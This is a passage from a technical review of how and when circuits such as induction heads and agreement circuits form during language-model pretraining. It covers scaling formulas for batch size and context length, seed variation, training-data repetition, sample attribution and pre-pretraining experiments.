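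Early on, the model relied more on features for particular words and word pieces. By 4 billion tokens, features for broader groups of words had become important. Others emerged later, although accuracy barely changed between 4 and 286 billion tokens. OLMo 1B went through a similar shift over a longer period. A model can therefore learn agreement by 4 billion tokens and still replace much of what it uses for the task later.

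Like a normalised head score, the relative effect shows how an effect is distributed over training but not how strong it is. Bayazit and colleagues limited this problem by choosing features with large effects. But they interpreted the features by hand, examined one layer and used gradients to estimate the effects. They also did not trace how the features connect, so their results date parts of the model's representation of agreement rather than a circuit.

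Finding the agreement circuit itself at successive checkpoints would not necessarily solve this, because the circuits that EAP-IG finds for different tasks share many MLPs. In Li and Subramani's tests on fully trained models, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. Their six tasks included IOI but not agreement. The overlap is a particular concern for agreement because MLPs dominate its circuit.

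The most direct evidence on how agreement circuits develop comes from *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026). It measured how similar the circuits for different languages were in a 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 300,000. Similarity tended to increase over training. For some pairs of languages it rose sharply and then levelled off, while for others it grew more gradually.

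In a smaller BLOOM model, Bayazit and colleagues also found that languages shared more features late in training. They compared the ten most important features for number agreement in each language. The overlap was moderate at 6 billion tokens, slightly lower at 55 billion for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and clearly higher at 341 billion. Accuracy was similar at 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, so much of the sharing developed after the model could already do the task.

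## Testing whether model size changes the date

The claim that a circuit forms at the same token count in models of every size assumes that size has no effect of its own, that tokens are the right measure of training progress, that runs of the same size agree closely, and that what holds for one circuit holds for others. The evidence is best for induction heads. When models share a batch size and context length, a hundredfold difference in size probably changes the token count at which induction heads form by less than a factor of two, if at all. When batch size or context length differs, the token counts differ too.

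### A formula for induction heads

Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models of three sizes on one billion tokens of English web text and added six Pythia models.

| Models | Layers | Batch size (sequences) | Context length (tokens) | Models in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, 50 million | 2 | 4–512 | 32–2,048 | 15 |
| GPT-2 style, 125 million | 12 | 16–256 | 32–2,048 | 7 |
| GPT-2 style, 350 million | 24 | 16–256 | 32–2,048 | 7 |
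| Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion | 6–32 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 6 |

They also trained the smallest model with context lengths of 4, 8 and 16, but left those runs out because no induction heads formed. For the 50-million-parameter model, they used a batch size of 16 sequences when varying the context length and a context length of 1,024 when varying the batch size.

For each of the 35 models, they took the first knot of the prefix-matching score as the date. They then fitted a linear regression to the logarithms of the number of steps, the batch size B and the context length C. Written without logarithms, the result is:

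steps = T ÷ (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

tokens = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

T is e^13.26, or about 574,000. The second formula follows from the first, because the token count is the number of steps multiplied by B × C.

The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the fit because both include the factor B × C, which varies about 4,000-fold between the models. Predicting the number of steps is a harder test. When the researchers fitted the formula to 28 models and applied it to the other seven, in five different splits, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variance in the logarithm of the steps.

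The models used to fit the law span a factor of about 140 in size, just over two orders of magnitude, and three and a half orders of magnitude in tokens per step. The paper describes the law as holding over wider ranges, with more than three orders of magnitude in model size and five in tokens per step.

The next table compares the dates the formula gives with the average dates in the six set-ups that Aoyama and colleagues ran with three seeds. The averages are converted from logarithms.

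| Batch × context | Observed steps | Steps from the formula | Observed tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 | 21 |
| 16 × 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 | 28 |
| 16 × 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 | 53 |
| 16 × 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 | 94 |
| 128 × 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 | 127 |
| 512 × 1,024 | 810 | 780 | 426 |

The formula is usually within about 30% of the observed date, but it is much less accurate for the longest context. The exponents also depend on which models are in the fit. When the fit includes only these six set-ups, the batch exponent in the steps formula averages 0.47 instead of 0.37.

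### How large an effect of size the data allow

The formula leaves out model size because size did not help predict the date. In a regression that included it, the number of steps before induction heads formed was proportional to the parameter count raised to the power −0.0027 (p = 0.966). By this estimate, a model a hundred times larger would form induction heads in about 1% fewer steps.

The effect of model size is far from statistically significant, but it may not be zero. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from −0.130 to 0.125. For a hundredfold increase in size, that range corresponds to anything from 45% fewer steps to 78% more. An effect near either end would be hard to see in Pythia's checkpoints, because the step count doubles from one checkpoint to the next in this period.

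The exponent for size depends somewhat on the measure. It is also close to zero for logit attribution and accuracy, but it is 0.13 for the mean rank of the correct token. At that value, a model a hundred times larger would start to improve after 1.8 times as many steps. This estimate is not significant either, since its interval, from −0.07 to 0.33, includes zero.

Part of the uncertainty arises because the regression cannot fully separate the effect of model size from the effect of training on more tokens per step. Every model above 350 million parameters belongs to Pythia and trains on 2.1 million tokens per step, while the GPT-2-style models use at most about half a million. Only the comparison among the six Pythia models avoids this problem, but their learning rates fall as size increases.

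The GPT-2-style models do not have the learning-rate problem, because all three sizes share a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴. They are the cleanest evidence that size does not change the timing, although they cover only a sevenfold range of sizes. Their depth ranges from two layers to 24, so layers beyond the two that induction heads require do not seem to delay or speed up their formation much.

### The formula applied to Pythia

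For Pythia, B is 1,024 and C is 2,048:

steps = 574,000 ÷ (1,024^0.37 × 2,048^0.62) = 574,000 ÷ (13.0 × 113) ≈ 390

At 2,097,152 tokens per step, this is 0.82 billion tokens. Using the coefficients before rounding gives 0.86 billion.

The formula gives the same date for all Pythia sizes, which is earlier than other published dates. Aoyama and colleagues do not list the observed dates for their six Pythia models, but they plot them close to the prediction on axes that cover several orders of magnitude. In the earlier study by Aoyama and Wilcox, the best head in each of three Pythia sizes crossed a threshold between 1.07 and 2.10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues saw induction heads emerge soon after 2 billion tokens.

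Most of this gap probably comes from the dating rule. The formula predicts when the score starts to rise, while the other dates mark a point after it has risen. A similar gap appears under very different settings in Aoyama and Wilcox's two-layer model, which trained on four sequences of 1,024 tokens per step. The formula predicts a start at 19 million tokens, and the score crossed the threshold between 32 and 64 million. The threshold date is therefore 1.7 to 3.4 times the predicted start, compared with 1.3 to 2.6 times in Pythia.

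The formula's prediction for Pythia could also be too early, because the number of steps falls more slowly at large batch sizes and context lengths. Increasing the batch from 128 to 512 sequences reduced the steps by 16%, whereas the formula implies 40%. Doubling the context length from 1,024 to 2,048 reduced them by 11% instead of 35%. Pythia uses a context length of 2,048 and an even larger batch.

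If the number of steps stopped falling at about 810, the rise in Pythia would start at 1.7 billion tokens, which is too late for at least one model. The head that became the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B was below the noise level at 0.54 billion tokens and above it at 1.07 billion, so its rise began in the interval that contains the formula's prediction. Any error in the formula is therefore probably smaller than the difference between dating rules.

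### Neither steps nor tokens stay fixed

If induction heads needed a fixed number of training steps to form, batch size and context length would have no effect, and both exponents in the steps formula would be 0. If they needed a fixed amount of text, both exponents would be 1. The estimates are 0.37 for batch size (95% interval 0.29 to 0.45) and 0.62 for context length (0.47 to 0.76), which rules out both hypotheses.

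| Change | Steps needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Double the batch size | 0.77 times | 1.55 times |
| Double the context length | 0.65 times | 1.30 times |
| Double both | 0.50 times | 2.01 times |

Training steps that use more text have a larger effect, but the effect grows less than proportionally with the amount of text. The quantity that stays constant is steps × B^0.37 × C^0.62, which Aoyama and colleagues call the number of token-weighted updates.

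The Pythia models form induction heads at similar token counts partly because Biderman and colleagues gave them all the same batch size, which is unusual. They estimate that the 70-million-parameter model's batch is eight times the usual size for such a model. With a conventional batch of 128 sequences, the formula puts the start of induction heads in that model at 0.22 billion tokens instead of 0.82 billion. In a suite where batch size grows with model size, larger models would seem to form the circuit later even if model size itself had no effect.

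Two models can also form induction heads at different points in training when they train on the same number of tokens per step. OLMo 2 1B uses about half as many sequences per step as Pythia, each twice as long. The formula gives more weight to context length than to the number of sequences, so it predicts that OLMo 2 1B will form induction heads after 16% fewer tokens than Pythia. OLMo 2's public checkpoints are too far apart to test this prediction.

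Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the benefit of a larger batch stops at the critical batch size. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to change the weights. More sequences reduce the noise, but once the estimate is good enough, they hardly improve the step. Induction heads then form after the same number of steps, so the number of tokens needed grows in proportion to the batch size. In their two-layer models, the number of steps changed little above 128 sequences per batch. Longer contexts might eventually delay induction heads because a head has more positions to search, but the researchers consider this only a plausible explanation for what they saw in a few runs.

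The exponents may not hold for every training recipe. Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak learning rate for all batch sizes, whereas developers often raise it for larger batches. Raising it could reduce the number of steps further and bring the result closer to a fixed token count.

### Differences between runs of the same size

When Aoyama and colleagues repeated some set-ups with new seeds, the standard deviation of the date reached about 16%. With that much spread, two runs of the same model could easily differ by a factor of 1.5. At the 8% found for the largest batch, they could differ by a factor of 1.25. Differences smaller than these between single runs are not evidence that size changes the date. These figures come from two-layer models, and three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread.

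The ten runs per size in PolyPythias would allow a better test, but Van der Wal and colleagues did not date circuits in them. They did train small classifiers, called probes, to read information such as parts of speech, named entities and sentiment from the models' internal vectors. At all five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, the probes began to improve around step 1,000 and levelled off around step 10,000. The curves for different sizes had an average correlation of 0.99.

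A correlation this high shows that the curves have the same overall shape, but it is not a sensitive test of timing. The improvement happens over a tenfold increase in training, so shifting one curve by a few hundred steps would barely lower the correlation.

Van der Wal and colleagues also found that different runs of the same size behave very similarly early in training. They measured how often two runs chose the same answers to multiple-choice questions, using a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The score peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and fell to 0.5 by step 10,000. The researchers suspect that the runs agree early on because they all start with the same wrong answers. This early agreement is therefore weak evidence that the runs have formed the same circuits.

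Another of their measures does differ between model sizes. They summarised each checkpoint with statistics of its weights, such as their average size and spread, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. The table shows when the models left the first state. It excludes the two 410-million-parameter runs with loss spikes.

| Parameters | Average step | Standard deviation between runs |
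|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 | 700 |
| 31 million | 7,000 | 700 |
| 70 million | 6,000 | 600 |
| 160 million | 2,000 | 0 |
| 410 million | 18,000 | 22,600 |

The 160-million-parameter model left the first state after a third as many steps as the 70-million-parameter model, a difference much larger than the spread between seeds. But the researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each size, so the first state may not mean the same thing in both. They caution that showing these states are connected to circuits may require experiments that intervene in training.

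### Behavioural phases at different sizes

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, asked whether language models go through the same stages of behaviour in the same order. They examined 1,418 checkpoints, including checkpoints from Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the PolyPythias runs and GPT-2 models of two sizes. They also trained 18 small models, six with Pythia's transformer design, six with Mamba and six with RWKV. Mamba and RWKV process text without standard attention.

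At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to tens of thousands of words in natural sentences. They then tested how well three simple properties predicted these probabilities: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it (its 5-gram probability), and how similar it is in meaning to the rest of the context. All the models went through three phases:

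1. Predictions increasingly follow word frequency.
2. The influence of word frequency falls and that of the 5-gram probability rises sharply.
3. Both influences change more slowly and begin to stabilise.

At the peak of the first phase, the three properties explained 86% to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. Runs with different seeds were almost indistinguishable for most of training.

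The phases occurred in the same order at every size, but their timing varied. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, whereas the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 model entered them later than the 117-million-parameter one. The curves for different seeds were very similar, so neither pattern is likely to be due to chance.

Counting tokens did not explain when the phases occurred any better than counting steps. The GPT-2 models and the 18 new models trained on about 0.5 million tokens per step, a quarter as many as Pythia, yet they generally entered the phases after fewer steps. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts the opposite for induction heads, which should form after about 780 steps in models with these settings, twice as many as in Pythia. The two groups also trained on different text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of batch size,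 but it is a reason not to apply the induction formula to other changes in behaviour.

The phases do not show when attention circuits form, since models without standard attention go through them too. Michaelov and colleagues, however, cite evidence that induction heads, which copy patterns from the context, form only after a model has learned the common word sequences in its training data. If so, a larger model that learns those sequences sooner could also form induction heads sooner, but the dates in Pythia are too coarse to show this.

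### When larger models learn sooner

Tigges and colleagues were surprised to find that, beyond a certain size, adding parameters stopped speeding up learning. They cite two earlier studies that found the opposite trend on some tasks, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and a paper by Rae and colleagues on the language model Gopher. In their own results, larger models do learn sooner at the low end of the size range, up to 410 million parameters on IOI.

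One way to reconcile these findings is to separate how soon a model learns an ability from how well it performs on average. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that the final loss of Pythia models falls in inverse proportion to the 0.083 power of their parameter count, excluding embeddings. By this rule, the 2.8-billion-parameter model ends with a loss about a third lower than the 70-million-parameter model's. It will also need fewer tokens to reach any loss that it can reach. But this loss is an average over all the text, so the larger model's loss can be lower because it has learned more things, even if both models formed their induction heads at the same time.

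The dating rule can create a similar difference for a single ability. If two models start to improve at the same time but the larger one improves faster, the larger one will cross a threshold earlier, even though the first knot falls at the same point in training for both. Anyone who claims that larger models learn sooner should therefore specify whether they start sooner or improve faster.

The larger Pythia models were trained with lower learning rates, which could also hide a tendency for larger models to form circuits earlier, although these models still entered the behavioural phases earlier. The evidence against such a hidden tendency is that three GPT-2-style models with equal learning rates formed circuits at similar times, but the largest of them has only 350 million parameters.

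### Explanations for similar timing

The leading explanation is the quantization model, in which the shared training text sets the order and timing of what models learn. Michaud and colleagues treat a model's abilities as a list of separate skills, or quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. The theory assumes that the k-th most useful skill helps on a share of the text

p(k) ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. It also assumes that the number of steps needed to learn a skill is proportional to 1/p(k), so a skill that is useful a quarter as often takes four times as long. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters c, a model with P parameters has room for about P/c of them. Size then determines how far down the list a model gets, while frequency determines when it reaches each skill.

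This fits the broad pattern in Pythia, where most models learn IOI at similar token counts and the smallest never learns it. But Tigges and colleagues did not measure how often the training text requires IOI or the other skills, so they could not test whether frequency predicts when models learn each skill.

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory by training small networks on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to decide whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks appeared much more often than others, and the networks learned them roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly because the drops came at different times. Wider networks learned more subtasks.

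The theory leaves model size out of its formula for learning time without explaining why small and large models should take the same time to learn a skill. It also does not match how induction heads respond to batch size. One version of the theory requires a fixed number of examples of a skill, which would mean a fixed token count, and another requires a fixed number of steps. The measured exponents lie between the two.

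Language models also fit the idea of separate skills less neatly than the artificial problem does. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most individual tokens falls at several model sizes rather than just one. They interpret this as a sign that most predictions draw on several skills. IOI is a clear example because its circuit combines several kinds of head.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the theory for usually treating skills as independent. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the IOI circuit needs induction heads, so it cannot work before they form, however often the text requires IOI. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence from language-model checkpoints that models learn simple tasks before the tasks that combine them. If skills build on one another in this way, IOI could appear at a similar time in different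 models partly because induction heads do.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "Domino" model as a rival to the quantization model. In the Domino model, learning one skill allows the next to be learned. The paper compares the two theories by the exponents they predict for how fast loss falls with model size and with training steps. The quantization model predicts a larger exponent for size, while the Domino model predicts equal exponents, which the paper describes as closer to published results. Pythia would be a poor test of this difference because its exponent for size is 0.083, for which the quantization model predicts a nearly equal 0.077 for steps.

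Tigges and colleagues also suggest that the relevant heads can form only so fast, even in large models, and that this limits how fast performance can improve. This accounts for the behaviour but doesn't explain why the limit exists. The critical batch size may be the reason. If a head takes several hundred good updates to form, and the batch is already large enough to make each update nearly as good as possible, adding more text per step will not help. Adding parameters may not help either, since each update can only move the weights so far. Training models of several sizes with different learning rates would test this explanation, because if it is right, a higher rate should make the heads form earlier at every size.

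### Why the largest models learn IOI more slowly

The main exceptions to the pattern are the Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, which learn IOI more slowly than the mid-sized ones. With only one run of each, this could be partly due to chance, but both models show the same delay.

Their low learning rate may explain part of the delay, but probably not all of it. The peak rate falls by almost half between the 410-million and 2.8-billion-parameter models, yet both are among the fastest to learn the task. It falls by only a quarter between the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models. For the learning rate alone to cause the delay, the smaller reduction would have to matter much more than the larger one.

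The number of layers or heads is an even less likely cause, because the 2.8-billion-parameter and 6.9-billion-parameter models have the same number of each. The larger model's internal vectors are longer (4,096 numbers instead of 2,560), so if size is responsible, the effect has to come from this greater width.

The two slow models also seem to have been initialised differently from the rest, and the 6.9-billion model's final loss suggests that something other than size sets it apart. When Michaud and colleagues plotted final loss against model size for seven Pythia models, the six smaller models followed the power law but the 6.9-billion model did not, and they left it out when calculating the exponent. They did not test the 12-billion model. An unusual initialisation could affect both the 6.9-billion model's loss and its progress on IOI.

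These models are not delayed in everything they learn. Aoyama and colleagues included the 6.9-billion-parameter model in their regression and found that size had no significant effect on when induction heads form. Michaelov and colleagues found that larger Pythia models generally enter the behavioural phases earlier. The cause of the two models' delay on IOI therefore seems to act later in training or on other parts of the circuit.

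Researchers could test the learning-rate explanation by training the 410-million-parameter model with the two largest models' peak learning rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and seeing whether it learns IOI later. Reaching 8 billion tokens would take only about 70 GPU-hours at the speed Biderman and colleagues report. To test the initialisation, researchers could use the suspected settings of the larger models in a smaller one and change nothing else.

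## What moves the date

To find out why a circuit forms when it does, researchers change one part of training and check whether it forms earlier or later. Most of these experiments concern induction heads. Researchers have varied the amount of repetition in the training text, removed or duplicated particular samples, modified the attention heads, and started training from weights that already contain the circuit.

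### Repetition and the steepness of the rise

An induction head can lower the loss only if the text repeats itself. To test how much repetition matters, Aoyama and colleagues cut web text into passages of 64 tokens and varied the share of passages in which at least one pair of adjacent tokens occurs more than once. They kept the batch size and context length constant.

When only 30% of passages had a repeated pair, the model formed no induction heads. Above that level, more repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply and reach a higher final value, but it did not significantly change when the rise began. Batch size had the opposite effect:

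| Change | Start of the rise, in steps | Steepness of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batch | Earlier | No clear effect |
| Longer context | Earlier | Steeper |
| More passages with repeated pairs | No significant effect | Steeper |

A longer context adds tokens to each training step and contains more repeated token pairs. More than 95% of sequences of 16 tokens or fewer contain no repeated pairs.

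The evidence that repetition leaves the start unchanged is weak. More repetition tended to go with an earlier start (rank correlation −0.64), and the p-value of 0.12 implies that the test included only seven models. Repetition would also make the date earlier if the heads were dated by a threshold, because it makes the curve steeper.

### How much repetition is enough

Aoyama and colleagues then separated two aspects of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same sequence. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before.

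For example, in the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens have occurred before, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four are followed by the same token as before (A by B, and E by F). B is now followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the final F, so the reliability is 2/4, or 0.5.

The researchers generated training text from the word-pair statistics of real web text, but imposed a chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each 64-token sequence. They combined ten frequencies (0.01 to 0.9) with six reliabilities (0.1 to 0.9) and trained a two-layer model on each of the 60 combinations. This formula fits the best prefix-matching score at the end of training:

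score = σ(4.299 × (0.472 ln P_A + 1.251 ln P_B + 2.322))

P_A is the frequency, P_B is the reliability, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The score is 0.5 when the expression in the outer brackets is zero, which gives the boundary between models with and without clear induction heads:

P_B = 0.156 × P_A^−0.378

If one token in ten is a repeat, P_A is 0.1 and 0.1^−0.378 is 2.39, so the boundary is at a reliability of 0.37. In the experiment, heads formed at this frequency when the reliability was 0.3 or higher, but not at 0.1 or 0.2, so the boundary is approximate and heads can form slightly below it.

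Reliability matters more than frequency, since doubling reliability has the same effect on the predicted score as raising frequency about sixfold. When reliability was 0.1, no heads formed even if 90% of tokens were repeats. This makes sense because a head that copies the earlier continuation would be wrong nine times out of ten.

The boundary does not hold for natural text. In CC-100, the web collection on which Aoyama and colleagues trained their other models, 64-token sequences have an average frequency of 0.17 and a reliability of 0.07. The formula would require a reliability of 0.30, yet models trained on these sequences do form induction heads. One possible reason is that some natural passages, such as lists, repeat themselves far more than average, whereas the generated text has the same rate of repetition throughout.

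The two measures are still useful for comparing collections of text. The next table gives averages for sequences of 1,024 tokens, using GPT-2's tokenizer:

| Collection | Frequency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Dolma | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| FineWeb | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| CC-100 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

Pythia was trained on the Pile, which is much more repetitive than the collections of only web pages. This could help explain why Pythia 1B ended up with more strong induction heads than OLMo 1B, but nobody has tested it by training the same model on both kinds of text.

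Properties of text other than repetition matter too. Aoyama and colleagues also trained models on nine artificial languages. With very high repetition, heads with the characteristic attention pattern formed for every language where the next token depends on the current one, and for no others. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, they formed for only one language. Like natural language, it had a few very common words, many rare ones, and categories of words that behave alike.

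### Whether longer contexts speed up or delay induction heads

According to the batch-and-context law, doubling the context length cuts the number of steps before induction heads form by about 35%. But Aoyama and colleagues cite *The Emergence of Sparse Attention* (Zucchet and colleagues, 2025), which found that longer contexts delayed learning in an associative-recall task. In this task, the model sees a list of pairs and has to recall the partner of one item. The same study found that repetition in the training data helped.

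Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found an even stronger delay in a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training in this setting can change the weights in only 19 independent directions, and found that three of these account for the formation of the induction head. Within those three directions, the time until the head forms grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length quadruples the time.

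When training is measured in tokens, the batch-and-context law also predicts a delay, of about 30% for each doubling of the context. The disagreement is therefore only about the number of steps.

The rest of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks. In ordinary pretraining, a longer context has three effects:

- Each step uses more tokens, so its estimate of how to change the weights is better.
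- Each sequence contains more repeated pairs.
- The head has to find the right token among more candidates, often further back.

The first two help and the third hurts. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the first two dominate in their models, while the recall task mainly isolates the third. If so, the two results are compatible.

It also implies that the law should fail for long enough contexts, because the benefits level off while the search keeps getting harder. Models that Aoyama and colleagues trained with 128 sequences per step and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens show some sign of this, since the longest contexts seemed to delay the heads. Until researchers confirm this, it is risky to apply the law to contexts much longer than 2,048 tokens, the longest in the fit. A direct test would keep the tokens per step and the amount of repetition fixed and change only the distance between the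 repeated pairs.

### Which training samples matter most

Averages over a whole collection do not reveal which texts help a head to form. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated this for individual training samples and then checked the estimates by retraining the four smallest Pythia models. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose an induction head and the part of training in which it forms.
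2. Give the model repeated random sequences and measure how much the head's output raises the logits of the tokens it should copy. Call this f.
3. For every training sample z in that period, calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's own weights.
4. Compare this gradient with the gradient of f to estimate whether training on the sample strengthens the head.

influence of z = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

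∇f and ∇L(z) are the two gradients, and H describes the curvature of the loss with respect to the head's weights. Chen and colleagues use an approximation of H because the exact version would take too much compute. A positive influence means more training on the sample should strengthen the head. The score covers only direct effects on that head, so it misses any indirect effect a sample has by first strengthening the previous-token head.

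The researchers then retrained the models with Pythia's original settings and data order, blocking the weight updates from the highest-scoring samples in some runs and inserting extra copies of those samples in others. They describe the selected samples as at most 10% of the total, although their duplication settings for the 160-million-parameter model come to 12% of the samples they analysed.

Blocking these samples delayed or weakened the induction heads in all four models, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Blocking or duplicating the same number of random samples had hardly any effect. The same kind of intervention worked for previous-token heads.

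Many of the most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX documents, program code, database rows and meaningless strings of repeated characters. But repetition alone does not explain their effect. Chen and colleagues also added control samples with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, from similar sources and with similar entropy (a measure of unpredictability), and these helped less than the samples chosen by influence.

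The influential samples were spread evenly over the period, even though the heads' scores rose steeply within it. Chen and colleagues also replaced the influential samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 of the 14-million-parameter model's training with influential samples from earlier or later steps. These also strengthened the head, and did so more than random replacements. When they blocked 95% of all samples in those 100 steps, the head still grew somewhat stronger.

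Text from any part of the period can help, so, at least for small models, a single stretch of text probably did not trigger the phase change that Olsson and colleagues saw.

The heads eventually reached similar scores with or without the intervention, so the samples affect how quickly an induction head forms more than how strong it becomes. In the repetition experiment of Aoyama and colleagues, however, less repetition led to weaker heads at the end of training. But they changed the text for the whole run, while Chen and colleagues changed it only for a short period and left plenty of other repetitive text in place.

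### The same text helps models of different sizes

Chen and colleagues also used a language model to turn 2,000 influential samples from the 14-million-parameter model into about 900 templates, and generated new text from them. They added this text shortly before or during the formation of the induction heads in each model:

| Parameters | End of the period studied (billion tokens) | Head's score without added text | Head's score with added text |
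|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 4.2 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 31 million | 2.5 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 70 million | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 160 million | 1.7 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

In the 160-million-parameter model, text based on the smallest model's samples raised the score by 10%, compared with 3% for text based on the model's own samples. The same kind of text therefore seems to help induction heads form across these sizes.

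The head formed later in the smaller model. Chen and colleagues saved many more checkpoints than the original Pythia runs did, so they could see that the head in the 14-million-parameter model strengthened mainly between steps 1,200 and 2,000, or 2.5 to 4.2 billion tokens. The head in the 160-million-parameter model had already reached a score of 0.51 by step 800, or 1.7 billion tokens, so the smaller model needed at least 1.5 times as much text. Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of size on when heads form, but their smallest model had 50 million parameters, so size may matter below that.

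The larger model also shows why dating a circuit by one head is risky. After the intervention, one induction head's score fell by 0.26 while others rose. In the 14-million-parameter model, scores changed by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction.

The interventions also changed in-context learning. Models made less use of earlier text when Chen and colleagues delayed the induction heads, and more when they strengthened the heads. This is stronger evidence of a causal link than the heads and in-context learning appearing at the same time. Still, repetitive text could also teach a model other ways to use its context, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out such hidden common causes.

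### Removing the need for a second layer

A standard induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues removed this requirement with a small change to the attention heads, which they called smeared keys. Each key becomes a mixture of the keys at the current and previous positions:

new kⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the key at position j, and α is a number each head learns. If σ(α) is 1, the head works as usual. If it is lower, the key at "sat" in "The cat sat" also carries information about "cat". A later "cat" can then attend to "sat" directly, without relying on another head.

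With this change, even one-layer models showed the sharp improvement in in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and models with two or more layers showed it earlier than usual. Part of the normal wait is therefore probably the time a model needs to build a previous-token head and connect it to the induction head.

The experiment also tests whether induction heads cause the improvement. If they were only one of several causes, making them easier to form should have made only part of the improvement happen earlier. Olsson and colleagues found that the results matched what they expected if induction heads were the main cause. However, smeared keys would help any mechanism that needs to know the preceding token. The change also made less difference in larger models, and the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions about those models.

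### Starting with the circuit in place

Another way to change the date is to give the model an induction circuit before its main training begins. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) did this in models with 127 million parameters, using pre-pretraining, a short phase of training on other data before ordinary pretraining. They then replaced the tokenizer and reset the weights that convert tokens to vectors and back, so the models could not keep anything tied to particular tokens. After that, they trained the models on English web text.

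They measured the benefit in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. After 10 million words of the main training, the best models had these advantages over a model that started from random weights:

| Data in the first phase | Reduction in perplexity |
|---|---|
| English | 45% |
| Turkish | 37% |
| German | 35% |
| English with each word replaced by its part of speech | 20% |
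| Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of nested and crossing brackets | 11% |

The results for German and Turkish suggest that most of the benefit does not come from knowledge of English. For the models trained first on English or on parts of speech, the advantage shrank as the randomly initialised model formed its own induction heads, between about 15 and 30 million words (21 to 42 million tokens). The batch-and-context law predicts that induction heads start forming at about 39 million tokens for these settings, within that range. After 300 million words, the English-trained model's advantage was about 1%, too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

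To find out whether the circuit was responsible, Fittschen and colleagues copied parts of the English-trained model into a randomly initialised one. They also did the reverse, replacing parts of the English-trained model with random weights. The table shows how much of the full benefit remained after 30 million words:

| Parts | Copied into a random model | Replaced in the English-trained model |
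|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| Two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 15% | 59% |
| First layer and these six heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |

The six heads account for most of the benefit, but they depend on the first layer. That layer's MLP adds a nearly constant vector at every position. The previous-token heads use this vector to attend by position, regardless of the token. Switching off this MLP reduced one previous-token head's score from 0.99 to 0.03.

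The copied weights might still have contained other useful information. To rule this out, Fittschen and colleagues built the circuit by hand in a random model, using statistics from the English-trained model but none of its weights. The hand-built induction heads scored 0.74 to 0.81 before any training, and after 30 million words, the model did as well as the one with the full first phase. For this architecture, at least, the circuit alone is enough to provide the early advantage.

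A head start can also make a model worse. Models whose first phase contained only one million words of natural language had perplexities 24% to 51% higher than the randomly initialised model after 10 and 30 million words. The researchers do not know why. The best results required a first phase of up to 100 million words, so the head start did not reduce the total amount of training.

Pre-pretraining also affects where the circuit forms. When Fittschen and colleagues trained the same randomly initialized model three times with different token vectors, data orders and tokenizers, no induction head appeared in the same place in all three runs. When they started from the English-trained model, the heads formed in nearly the same places. Researchers can therefore compare the date of a particular head across runs only if the runs inherit the circuit.

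### Whether earlier heads are more useful

Making induction heads form earlier does not necessarily produce a better model. In the models of Aoyama and colleagues, larger batches made the heads form after fewer training steps, but the final loss improved only up to a batch of 64 sequences and then got worse. This is partly because, with the same amount of text, a larger batch leaves fewer steps to learn everything else.

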